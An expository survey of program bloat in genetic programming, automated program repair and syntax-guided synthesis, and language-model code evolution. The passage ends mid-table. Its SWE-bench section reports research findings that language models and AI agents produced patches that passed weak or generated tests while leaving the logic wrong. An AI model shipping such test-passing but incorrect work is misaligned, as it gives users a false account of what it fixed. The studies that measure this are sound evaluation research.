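Langdon's *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* measured how fast programs grow in long runs. In earlier runs of up to 50 generations, program size had grown in proportion to the number of generations raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.5. Langdon had predicted that the power would eventually reach 2, so that doubling the length of a run would quadruple program size. In runs of up to 600 generations, growth reached this rate on a problem with continuous scores. On a problem with discrete scores, the population converged first, which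 limited growth. Some programs reached about a million nodes, and at that size crossover no longer disrupted their behavior.

### Splitting growth into selection and variation

An equation from population genetics, named after George Price, separates two ways in which the average of any trait can change from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × d)/w̄

Here z is a parent's size, w is its fitness (its relative number of offspring), w̄ is the average fitness, and d is the difference between a parent's size and the average size of its offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when larger programs tend to have more offspring, so the first term is the effect of selection. The second term is the effect of variation, averaged over all parents (E) with more weight on those that have more offspring.

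Take four programs with 3, 5, 7 and 9 nodes and fitnesses of 1, 1, 2 and 4.

1. Their average size is 6 and their average fitness is 2.
2. The average of size times fitness is (3 + 5 + 14 + 36)/4 = 14.5. The covariance is this figure minus the product of the two averages, or 14.5 − 12 = 2.5.
3. Dividing by the average fitness gives 1.25, so selection raises the average size from 6 to 7.25.

For subtree crossover, the second term is zero on average, because every node that leaves one parent goes to the other. This also holds in systems that keep only one of the two offspring, as long as each parent is equally likely to supply the main part of the tree. The expected average size of the next generation is therefore also 7.25. Apart from chance, crossover can increase the average program size only if larger programs already score better.

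Price's equation holds for any trait and any cause, so it does not explain why larger programs score better. In the lecture *Evolutionary Computation*, Altenberg also divides evolution into selection and transformation, and points out that neither produces significant adaptation by itself. Bloat, like adaptation, seems to need both selection and transformation.

### Why larger programs have the advantage

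Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, tested whether selection was necessary for bloat. Their programs steered a simulated ant along the Santa Fe trail, a standard problem in which the ant has to find food laid out in a winding line with gaps. They compared runs in which the score affected which programs reproduced with runs in which it did not. They concluded that selection caused the tendency to grow, even though the objective gave no credit for size. The encoding and operators alone were therefore not enough to cause bloat.

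They argue that once a run has found fairly good programs, improvements become rare, and the search mainly finds programs that score the same as existing ones. A solution usually has many more long versions than short ones, so a random program with the same score is more likely to be long.

The number of programs that compute the same thing rises quickly with length, even in a tiny language that contains only addition, x and 0. One program with a single node computes x. Two programs with three nodes compute it, x + 0 and 0 + x, as do 6 with five nodes, 20 with seven and 70 with nine. Redundancy made simple drawings common in Dawkins's biomorphs, but here it makes long genotypes common without changing the phenotype, which is what the program computes.

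In another early explanation, code that has no effect on the result tends to lie in small subtrees near the bottom of the tree. When crossover removes one of these, the score doesn't change, and the subtree that replaces it is larger on average. Crossover also removes larger subtrees that matter, but the offspring that lose them often score badly and aren't selected. Selection therefore keeps more of the offspring that grew.

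In 2007, Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli attributed bloat to the small programs that crossover produces. For example, if two parents have seven nodes each and every function has two inputs, each parent has four leaves. Crossover picks the top node of the first parent one time in seven and a leaf of the second four times in seven, so about 8% of offspring are a single leaf.

Repeated crossover has a predictable effect on the whole population. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, gave theoretical and experimental evidence that it pushes program sizes towards a particular distribution when every node is equally likely to be the crossover point. For functions with two inputs, the share of programs that contain n functions, and therefore 2n + 1 nodes, is:

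P(n) = (1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)^(n+1) × p^n

The constant p depends on the average program size. In the worked example, the average is 7.25 nodes and p is about 0.293. Under the formula, 29% of programs then have one node, 18% have three, and 24% have more than nine. Almost half the population is now too small to do much, even though the average is still 7.25. Even with an average of 101 nodes, nearly 6% of programs would be a single leaf.

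These small programs score badly on almost any practical problem, so selection picks parents that are larger than average. Crossover keeps the higher average size but produces more small programs, and the cycle repeats.

### Where the explanations conflict

Both explanations require selection, so the ant runs without selection cannot distinguish between them. Langdon and Poli regard growth as inherent in any search that combines a fixed objective with variable-length programs, whereas Dignum and Poli's mechanism depends on crossover. Ant programs also bloat when mutation is the only operator, so crossover bias cannot be the sole cause.

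The number of long programs doesn't fully explain growth either. If every program in a population had the same score, the covariance in Price's equation would be zero, and subtree crossover would leave the expected average size unchanged. For programs to grow, long ones must have some advantage, for example because crossover is less likely to damage them. This would also explain why growth slowed in Langdon's discrete problem, where the population converged and selection had fewer differences to act on.

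Experiments with a mutation that adds as many nodes as it removes on average suggest that bloat has more than one cause. Hill climbing and simulated annealing, which alter one program at a time, did not bloat with this mutation, but did with one that ignored length. Population-based search bloated with both mutations. A bias towards sampling long programs can explain the growth in the single-program searches, but competition within a population must also contribute somehow. One possible explanation is that large programs are copied more accurately, because a random change is more likely to hit code that does nothing.

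### A narrow band of tree shapes

Two programs of the same size can have very different shapes. Size can also vary widely among trees of the same depth. A tree of two-input functions with 15 steps from the top node to the deepest leaf can have anywhere from 16 to 32,768 leaves. Daida and Hilss (2003), in *Identifying Structural Mechanisms in Standard Genetic Programming*, argued that the operators favour a small part of this range.

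Their reasoning starts with a tree that has one function and two leaves, where each of the three nodes is equally likely to be changed. If the right leaf grows into a subtree of three nodes, the next change falls in that subtree with probability 3/5 and on the left leaf with probability 1/5. If the subtree then grows to five nodes, the probabilities become 5/7 and 1/7. Parts of a tree that have grown are more likely to grow further, which produces uneven trees that are neither very full nor very narrow.

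Daida and Hilss built this idea into a model that grows trees at random without any objective, and used it to predict a band of likely shapes for depths up to 26. They then ran genetic programming 1,000 times on each of four problems, with 4,000 programs and up to 50 generations per run. In two problems, programs had to match a polynomial, and in the other two they had to imitate a multiplexer, a circuit that uses some of its inputs to select one of the others. They compared their predictions with an earlier account, set out in works such as *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (Langdon, Soule and colleagues, 1999), in which populations move at random among the possible tree shapes.

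| Problem | Best programs inside the growth model's band | Best programs inside the random-walk band |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 97% | 61% |
| Sixth-degree polynomial | 95% | 43% |
| Multiplexer with 6 inputs | 93% | 15% |
| Multiplexer with 11 inputs | 92% | 0.62% |

The comparison somewhat favours the growth model, whose band covers about 98% of the shapes it predicts, compared with 90% for the other model. That difference is too small to explain the results for the multiplexers. Programs evolved for four different objectives had shapes that a model with no objective had largely predicted. Selection still affected where in the band the programs ended up. Daida and Hilss conceded that these runs did not show that shapes outside the band were hard to reach.

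Daida and other colleagues tested that directly with the Lid problem, in which the objective asks for nothing except a shape. Programs consist of one function, which joins two subtrees, and one kind of leaf. The user specifies a target depth D and a target number of leaves T. A tree with depth d and t leaves scores:

score = A × (1 − |D − d|/D) + B × (1 − |T − t|/T)

The second part counts only if the depth is exactly right. The weights A and B add up to 100. Kim, Kim and McKay (2011), in *Structural Difficulty in Estimation of Distribution Genetic Programming*, report that Daida used 1,000 runs of 200 generations with 500 programs each.

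If the target is 256 leaves, the tree can have any depth from 8 to 255. Standard genetic programming reliably found trees of intermediate depth, up to about 60, but struggled with very full and very narrow ones. With a target depth of 15, it never found a tree with 4,096 leaves, although that is only an eighth of the maximum.

The scoring rule accounts for some of the difficulty with narrow trees. Suppose the target is a depth of 100 with 256 leaves, and the weights are 30 for depth and 70 for leaves. A tree of depth 99 scores 29.7 however many leaves it has. A tree with the correct depth but 600 leaves scores only 5.9, because its leaf term is negative. Selection then works against trees that have reached the right depth. This cannot explain the failure to find the tree with 4,096 leaves, since the leaf term there is negative only for trees with more than 8,192 leaves.

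### Rare shapes or poor connections

Very full and very narrow trees make up a small share of all trees, but Kim and colleagues conclude that this rarity cannot explain why searches miss them. They cite *Representation and Structural Difficulty in Genetic Programming* (Nguyen, McKay and Essam, 2006), which used a different encoding of the same trees, based on a kind of grammar that lets the search insert and delete small pieces. The search had much less difficulty with this encoding. According to Kim and colleagues, extreme shapes are about as rare under it, but each tree has many more neighbours. The comparison is imperfect because Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the usual population with hill climbing.

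Kim and colleagues kept the Lid objective and the same set of trees but replaced crossover with a table of probabilities. Their algorithm builds new trees at random from the table, picks the best, and adjusts the table to make trees like those more likely. One version used a single set of probabilities for the whole tree. With a target of 256 leaves, it found no solutions outside depths of 20 to 100 and few within them. The other version used separate probabilities for each depth and found the tree with 4,096 leaves at depth 15 in every run, using populations of only 50.

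The way a search generates trees can determine whether it finds a particular shape, even when the objective rewards only that shape. But the better version's success rate still fell rapidly when Kim and colleagues also specified how far the tree should lean left or right.

In the Lid problem only one combination of depth and leaves is correct, but most programming tasks have an enormous number of solutions, many of them padded with code that does nothing. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers generally believe that this bloat lets genetic programming get around the limits on tree shape, because some larger solution will have a shape that the search can easily reach. A user who needs only correct behaviour may therefore never notice the limits. They matter more to a user who wants the shortest solution, which may be a full or narrow tree.

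### Putting size into the objective

The most direct way to discourage bloat is to subtract a penalty from the score for each node, which makes size part of the written objective. If f is the original score, s the number of nodes and c the penalty per node, the new score is f − c × s. A penalty that is too small barely reduces bloat, and one that is too large produces tiny, useless programs. The right value of c depends on the problem and can change during a run.

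Price's equation can be used to choose c. The average size stays constant if the new score has no covariance with size, which requires c = Cov(s, f)/Var(s), where Var(s) is the variance of the sizes. In the worked example, the covariance is 2.5 and the variance is 5, so c is 0.5 and the four scores become −0.5, −1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. Adding 2 to each makes them positive, and reproduction in proportion to the resulting scores keeps the average size at 6.

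The penalty has also changed which programs are best. The nine-node program originally scored four times as much as the three-node one, and now they tie. When reproduction is proportional to the score, a weak penalty can even increase average program size. With c = 0.1, the average size after selection is 7.43, compared with 7.25 without a penalty, because subtracting from every score makes the remaining differences relatively larger.

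The system recalculates c in every generation. This gave close control over program size in 500-generation runs on the six-input multiplexer. Users could hold the average size at 150 nodes or make it rise steadily, and in one set of runs it followed a sine wave between 100 and 200. A simpler method, called Tarpeian, gives a score of zero to a random selection of larger-than-average programs without running them, which saves time.

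### Changing the operators or the range of sizes

Other remedies leave the objective unchanged. Size-fair crossover only inserts subtrees that are not much larger than the ones they replace. Hoist mutation replaces a subtree with a smaller piece of itself, and shrink mutation replaces it with a single leaf. Both mutations make the variation term in Price's equation negative, so they can offset growth due to selection. An operator that keeps size constant on average cannot do this, which fits the result that populations bloated even with length-neutral mutation.

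Many systems set a maximum program size or depth, but the limit can also affect the shape of the trees. Under a depth limit, populations fill up with bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while a size limit leads to long, stringy trees close to the maximum number of nodes. A common way to enforce the limit is to discard any offspring that is too large and copy its parent into the next generation instead. This favors parents near the limit, because they produce oversized offspring most often. Giving the oversized offspring a score of zero, or repeating the crossover, avoids the problem.

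Operator equalisation, which grew out of the crossover-bias explanation, controls the whole distribution of program sizes. The user sets a target share for each range of sizes, and the system accepts new programs to match those shares. This prevents crossover from filling the population with tiny programs, and there was almost no bloat in tests. This result does not prove the crossover-bias explanation, because a fixed distribution of sizes would stop growth from any cause.

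Both the recalculated penalty and operator equalisation can therefore control size closely, while length-neutral operators often fail to do so in populations. The penalty lowers the scores of large programs, including good ones. Equalisation doesn't change the scores, but someone must choose the distribution of sizes, and a poor choice could exclude the sizes at which good solutions exist. A later version adjusts the distribution during the run, allowing more programs of the sizes that have scored well.

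## What a larger space of programs does to repair and synthesis

A limit on program size keeps the search space small, but it also prevents the search from finding any program outside that space. Developers of program-writing systems therefore keep enlarging the space, and researchers in two fields have measured the effect. In automatic program repair, a system changes a faulty program until it passes a set of tests, which cover only some of the inputs the program will receive. In the kind of program synthesis described below, a system writes new code to satisfy a logical specification that covers every input. A separate tool either proves that the code satisfies the specification or finds an input on which it fails. Larger spaces caused problems in both fields, but they led to wrong programs only in repair.

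### Fixing bugs with GenProg

GenProg repairs C programs by genetic programming. In *GenProg*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues explain that the user supplies the faulty program, a test that exposes the bug, and several tests that the program already passes. A candidate's fitness is a weighted count of the tests it passes. In their experiments, the bug-exposing test had a weight of 10 and the others had a weight of 1 each. With five other tests, the faulty program scores 5 and a full repair scores 15. A candidate that passes the bug-exposing test but fails the other five scores 10, so it is likely to be chosen as a parent, but GenProg reports success only when a candidate passes every test.

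GenProg's mutation can delete a statement, insert a copy of another statement after it, or swap two statements. It concentrates on statements that only the failing test executes, and it inserts only code from elsewhere in the same program. Reusing code works when the programmers handled a similar situation correctly in another place. For example, the web server nullhttpd did not check the length a visitor claimed for a request, which let attackers run their own code. Another part of the server checked the length properly, and GenProg's repair sent requests through that part. If the program contains no suitable statements, the repair is outside GenProg's search space.

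Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest (2012), in *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair*, kept the tests fixed and varied how GenProg stores candidates, how it crosses and mutates them, and which statements it prefers to change. On a benchmark of 105 bugs from eight open-source programs, their recommended choices raised the number of repaired bugs from 55 to 60 and cut repair time for the harder ones by 17–43%. A bug counted as repaired if any patch passed the tests.

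### Patches that only pass the tests

A patch is plausible if it passes all the tests given to the system, and correct if it fixes the bug without breaking anything else. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind GenProg's figure of 55 repaired bugs. Only 110 were plausible. Most of the test scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error. The test script for the php interpreter was a php program that ran on the patched interpreter. If a patch made the interpreter crash, the script could crash too, and GenProg counted that as a pass. GenProg therefore received a weaker objective than its users thought they had written.

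Five of the 110 plausible patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 bugs. All but six of the 110 amounted to deleting a piece of the program or leaving a function early. Deletions often pass because the tests cover only part of what a feature should do. In libtiff, for example, a safety check sometimes stopped the program when it should not have. One test exposed this, but no test checked that the program stopped when it should. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

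Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality, by forcing a branch to go one way, making a function return early, or deleting a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. GenProg's ability to copy and swap statements gave it no advantage on this benchmark. Deletion is occasionally the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a bug in a php string comparison function for which Kali's patch is equivalent to the developers' own.

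GenProg did not find correct patches when it was given better tests. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong, and none after they added two more tests. The stricter tests could reject wrong patches, but GenProg could not find correct ones that were missing from its search space. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's.

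The search itself may also have been at fault. For most of the bugs, the faulty program failed only one test, so fitness could not distinguish a candidate that was halfway to a repair from one that had made no progress.

### A richer space and a better order

Fan Long and Martin Rinard designed SPR to search a space that contains more of the correct patches. SPR can add a condition to an existing if statement, put a new condition around any statement, insert an early exit, initialise memory, or replace one variable, constant or function with another. It tries these patches in a fixed order and does not evolve them.

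The number of possible conditions is huge, so SPR checks whether any condition could work before looking for one. In *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*, Long and Rinard illustrate this with a crash in PHP. The code decided whether it had received a string by checking for a nonzero length. A null value arrived as a string of length zero, so the code took the wrong branch.

1. SPR finds that the failing test always runs a statement in the wrong branch, while the 6,974 passing tests rarely do. It therefore targets the if statement that leads there.
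2. It changes the condition from "the length is not zero" to "the length is not zero, or C", where C is a placeholder.
3. It runs the failing test repeatedly with different true and false values for C until the output is correct. If no values worked, it would drop this change without trying a single real condition.
4. It records the values of variables at that point and looks for a condition that is true when C has to be true and false when C has to be false. "The string exists" fits.
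5. It runs all the tests with that condition in place.

The resulting patch is equivalent to the one php's developers wrote. But SPR's first plausible patch is often wrong, and Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury found in *Angelix* that many of SPR's plausible patches still delete functionality.

Prophet, a successor to SPR, searches the same space with the same tests but in a different order, set by a statistical model trained on 777 patches by human programmers. If some of those patches came from the faulty program, Prophet uses a model trained without them.

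Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, compared several orders for trying candidate patches. They used 69 of the 105 bugs, because the other 36 had turned out to be deliberate changes to what a program does. The search space contains a correct patch for 19 of the 69. The first plausible patch was correct for 7 of these 19 bugs in a random order, 8 when the most suspicious statements came first, 11 with SPR's handwritten rules, and 15 with Prophet's model. Changing only the order more than doubled the number of correct repairs. For five of the 19 bugs, every plausible patch was correct, so the tests were enough to select a correct patch in any order.

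The model also helps with another php bug, in which the interpreter reported an error when it should have reported nothing. The correct patch puts a condition around the error message. A wrong patch exits the function before it has filled in its result. Both patches pass all 6,957 tests, because the test that exposes the bug does not check the result. Prophet ranks the wrong patch lower because that patch inserts an exit before an assignment that the function still has to make.

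The model's ranking can also keep Prophet from finding a correct patch. One of the 36 deliberate changes dropped support for two-digit years, and both GenProg and Kali found the correct patch, which deletes the relevant code. Prophet's search space also contains this patch, but the model ranks it low because programmers' successful patches rarely only delete code.

### Sixteen search spaces for each bug

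Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, then varied the search space. SPR and Prophet normally consider the 200 most suspicious statements, and Long and Rinard also tried 100, 300 and 2,000. New conditions can normally test only whether a variable equals a constant or differs from it. Long and Rinard added an extension that also allowed "greater than", "less than" and comparisons between two variables, and another that let the systems replace a value with a short expression, such as a sum.

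These options give 16 spaces for each of the 69 bugs, or 1,104 in all. For 45 bugs, no space contained a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran both systems on the other 24 bugs in every space, which took 768 runs of up to 12 hours each.

Correct patches were rare. For 15 of the 24 bugs, no search space contained more than one, and the highest number for any bug was four. Outside php, wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. In the normal space, for example, Prophet found 2,564 test-passing patches for the 11 bugs outside php, and seven were correct. For the 13 php bugs, it found 285, and 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's 8,471 tests, since no other program in the benchmark had more than 773.

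The table adds up their results for php and the other programs in eight of the 16 spaces. Each figure is a number of bugs, and the last two columns count only bugs that had a correct patch in the space.

| Statements | Extensions | Correct patch in space | SPR: correct first | Prophet: correct first | Prophet: wrong first | Prophet: no patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 16 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
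| 200 (normal) | None | 19 | 11 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 | Conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 200 | Both | 20 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| 300 | None | 19 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 300 | Both | 23 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 2,000 | None | 20 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 | Both | 24 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest space contained correct patches for 24 bugs, compared with 19 in the normal space. But the number of bugs for which the first patch Prophet found was correct fell from 15 to 6, and for SPR it fell from 11 to 7. Enlarging the space sometimes helped, since both systems did better with 200 statements than with 100. Beyond 200 statements, no space gave either system more correct repairs than the normal one.

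A larger space can do harm by using up the 12-hour time limit or by adding wrong patches that pass the tests. The richer conditions at 200 statements show the effect of wrong patches alone. They added no new correct patches, and Prophet did not run out of time on any bug that had one, but it found a wrong patch first for four more bugs. SPR did no worse in this space, so the harm also depends on the order in which a system tries patches.

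In the largest space, most of Prophet's losses in php came from the time limit. Among php bugs with a correct patch, the number it failed to patch in time rose from zero to five, while the number for which it found a wrong patch first rose only from three to four. In the other programs, the main problem was wrong patches, which affected seven bugs, up from one. Despite php's large test suite, three of the four bugs that Prophet lost to richer conditions were in php.

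Ranking matters less when the tests are strong. Long and Rinard considered a programmer who reviews up to ten plausible patches for each bug and stops at the first correct one. In the normal space, Prophet's order would give this programmer a correct patch for 11 php bugs, compared with an average of 10.4 in a random order. Outside php, the figures are 5 and 2.1. When many wrong patches pass the tests, the order supplies much of the specification for the repair.

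Long and Rinard conclude that repair systems need information from outside the tests. Prophet gets it from patches written by people. The earlier system ClearView learned which conditions usually hold while a program runs normally and generated patches to restore them when they failed. It closed nine of the ten security holes in its evaluation and tried at most three patches for each.

### Synthesis with a grammar

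In syntax-guided synthesis, the search space is part of the written problem. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, give the standard definition, which puts two constraints on an unknown function f:

- a specification φ(f, x), which is a logical formula that must hold for every input x;
- a grammar E, which is the set of expressions that may serve as f.

A solution is an expression e in E for which φ(e, x) holds for every x. Whoever poses the problem has to write down the grammar that defines E, so the requirement that the solution belong to E is explicit. But the grammar also affects the search in ways its author may not expect.

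Many tools search in rounds, starting with no examples. In each round, a learner proposes an expression that agrees with all the examples collected so far. A checker then either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns a counterexample: an input on which the expression fails, with a correct output for that input. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again.

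Padhi and colleagues ran five such tools on 180 problems with six grammars, allowing 30 minutes per run. Each grammar contains the one before it:

- Equalities can state that two values are equal and combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not".
- Intervals adds "greater than" and "less than".
- Octagons adds addition and subtraction.
- Polyhedra adds multiplication by a constant.
- Polynomials adds multiplication of variables.
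- Peano allows arbitrary integer arithmetic.

Larger grammars let the tools solve some problems for the first time. But every tool also failed on some problems it could solve with a smaller grammar, and these failures became more common as the grammar grew. With the Polyhedra grammar, for instance, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 problems it could solve with one of the three smaller grammars.

### From 19 rounds to 88

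All 180 problems ask for a loop invariant, a condition that is true before a loop starts and remains true after every pass. Programmers use invariants to prove that a loop does what it should. The problem fib_19 concerns this program, in which all the variables are whole numbers:

```
assume 0 ≤ m ≤ n
x = 0
y = m
while x < n:
    x = x + 1
    if x > m:
        y = y + 1
assert y = n
```

If m is 2 and n is 5, y stays at 2 until x reaches 2, and then both rise together to 5. The invariant has to be strong enough to prove that y equals n at the end. Padhi and colleagues recorded how one tool, LoopInvGen, solved the problem with each grammar.

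| Grammar | Rounds | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Equalities | No solution | – |
| Intervals | 19 | 0.32 |
| Octagons | 57 | 2.49 |
| Polyhedra | 57 | 2.48 |
| Polynomials | 76 | 55.3 |
| Peano | 88 | 68.0 |

With Polyhedra and with Peano, the tool arrived at exactly the same invariant:

n ≥ y and y ≥ x and (m = y or (x ≥ m and x ≥ y))

The variable y is always the larger of m and x, and it never exceeds n. When the loop ends, x is at least n, so y equals n.

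This invariant only compares variables, so Intervals already contains it. Nothing that Peano adds to Intervals was needed for the final answer, but the additions gave the tool more wrong candidates to try, including one with the condition (m − n)(x − y) = 1.

A larger grammar also slows a tool because there is more to search. To separate the two effects, Padhi and colleagues compared pairs of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same problem with different grammars. The larger grammar performed worse in 65% of the pairs. In 67% of those, the number of rounds did not change, so the size of the space was the main cause. In another 27%, the number of rounds rose, which they attribute to overfitting, where the learner picks an expression that fits the examples but not the specification.

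One way to measure the potential for overfitting in program synthesis is to count the expressions in the grammar that agree with the current examples but violate the specification. Enlarging the grammar can never lower this count, because the larger grammar still contains all of those expressions.

### A limit for every learner

Padhi and colleagues also proved a no-free-lunch theorem about grammars. Suppose there are |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible outputs, and m is a number smaller than |X|. Let t be the sum of |X|! × |Y|^i / (|X| − i)! for i from 0 to m. If the grammar can express more than t different functions, then every learner fails to solve at least one solvable problem with m counterexamples.

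1. The learner follows fixed rules, so the counterexamples it has received, in order, determine its next guess.
2. There are t possible sequences of at most m counterexamples, so the learner can make at most t different guesses.
3. The grammar expresses more than t functions, so there is at least one that the learner never guesses.
4. If the specification accepts only that function, the learner cannot solve the problem with m counterexamples. Another learner, which happened to guess that function first, would need none.

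With three inputs, two outputs and one counterexample, t is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. Every learner therefore fails on at least one problem when the grammar can express all eight functions from those inputs to those outputs. This theorem concerns the worst problem for each learner, whereas the theorem over all encodings compares averages. A worst-case result does not predict how often a larger grammar will cause trouble in practice.

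Much of the trouble was avoidable in practice. When Padhi and colleagues ran each tool with several grammars in parallel and took the first solution, the number of failures tended to fall as the largest permitted grammar grew. They also devised hybrid enumeration, which searches the grammars in a single process, giving priority to short expressions from small grammars. On the problems from a 2018 competition, LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the winning tool solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. Like Prophet, hybrid enumeration improves the order of the search without changing the objective or the space.

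### The difference a checker makes

A wrong patch that passes the tests and an expression that overfits both fit all the examples available to the search but fail on some other input. A larger space contains at least as many such programs. In synthesis, the checker rejects them and the search continues. The grammar can slow the search or prevent it from finding a solution, but it can't make the tool return a program that violates the specification. In repair, nothing rejects a wrong patch that has passed the tests, so the space and the order of the search can determine whether the result is correct.

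For the same reason, starting with a small space is safer in synthesis than in repair. If a small grammar contains no solution, the synthesis tool can move on to a larger one. A repair system may find a wrong patch in the small space and stop. Five of Long and Rinard's 24 bugs have a correct patch only in the extended spaces. For three of those five, Prophet had already accepted a wrong patch in the normal space.

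A complete specification can still allow more than one correct result. Adding the condition x ≥ 0 to the invariant for fib_19 gives another valid invariant, and both meet the specification equally well. Which one the tool returns then depends on the grammar and the order of the search, although Polyhedra and Peano happened to give the same answer. The choice hardly matters for an invariant, since any valid one completes the proof. It would matter more for a program that has to run fast, if the specification included no speed requirement.

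Some synthesis tools work only from a user's examples. Padhi and colleagues exclude these tools from their definition of overfitting because any program that fits the examples counts as a solution. As in repair, such a program may still fail on new data. They cite work by Inala and Singh in which enlarging the grammar step by step also helped a tool of this kind, which then needed far fewer examples to find programs that worked on new data.

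### Patches by language models

Language models, which also supply the variation in recent systems for evolving code, can write almost any patch, so their search space excludes few correct repairs. Whether a patch counts as successful still depends on the tests. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source software.

SWE-bench's tests have turned out to be incomplete. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that the benchmark's validation skipped test files that the developers had not modified, which made systems look significantly better than they were. The study also generated tests to find inputs on which a passing patch and the developers' patch behave differently. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis that found wrong patches inflated success rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

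Giving a model tests to work towards can make overfitting worse. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model revised its code for 220 issues on which it had failed a set of generated tests. The revised code passed those tests on 22 issues, but on 14 of them it failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Overfitting remained common even when the model received only a pass or fail result and could not see the tests.

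*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an effort to strengthen the tests for 500 SWE-bench issues. The researchers examined 100 patches by AI agents that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others. None of these studies varied the space that the models could search, so they are evidence about weak tests, not the effect of a larger space.

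Stronger tests can also be too strict. For 53 of the 500 issues, the new tests at first required details specific to the reference patch, so they could have rejected correct repairs that worked differently. The researchers had to revise or remove those requirements.

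## Problem formulation and search method in code evolution with language models

Language models also write programs that search for answers to open mathematical problems. These answers are easier to score than program repairs, because a short program can usually measure their quality. Researchers can therefore change the search space or the search method and measure how much the best score changes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared several methods this way and concluded that the search space matters far more than the search method.

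### Language models as mutation operators

In code evolution, the genotype is the text of a program, and the phenotype is what the program outputs, such as a list of coordinates. The system keeps an archive of programs and repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs from the archive.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improved program.
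3. It runs the new program and passes the output to a scorer, which is the written objective.
4. It adds the new program and its score to the archive.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was one of the first such systems to produce results on open problems. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch beat the best known bounds for cap sets, which are sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines with thousands of samples from stronger models, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

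*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presents an open-source system that aims to use even fewer samples. The system adapts how it picks parents, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and learns which of several language models to query.

The mutation operators of genetic programming change code without regard to what it computes. A language model's changes depend on its training, so it is far more likely to produce programs that resemble solutions in its training data. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when they gave AlphaEvolve the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result whose best constant is attained by a bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve at once or within two iterations in every version of the experiment. A conventional optimiser would have returned a list of numbers that approximated the curve.

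The model's training helped less with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, where bell curves and simple step functions are not the best answers. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 without hints, below the known constant of about 1.5675.

The encoding also adds a bias. Many elegant mathematical objects have short programs that generate them, while a messy local optimum may have none. Georgiev and colleagues therefore suggest that searching among programs favours simplicity and structure, much as the biomorph encoding favoured simple drawings. But they usually ran AlphaEvolve in a "search mode", in which each program is itself a search that runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and returns the best object it finds. These programs can return objects with no short description. On the Kakeya needle problem, which concerns how much a set of thin triangles pointing in different directions can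 overlap, search mode produced irregular arrangements that covered less area than a well-known regular one.

### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems for which AlphaEvolve had reported results. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results came out.

The first baseline, independent sampling, sends the same prompt to the model repeatedly and returns the best result. The second, sequential sampling, starts with 20 programs. It picks three at random from those that ran successfully and shows them to the model, with their scores, when it asks for the next 20. After ten generations it restarts. Neither baseline uses fitness to choose which programs to build on.

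Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, enough for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. All received the same prompt, with as little mathematical advice as possible. The table includes AlphaEvolve for reference, although it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
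| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
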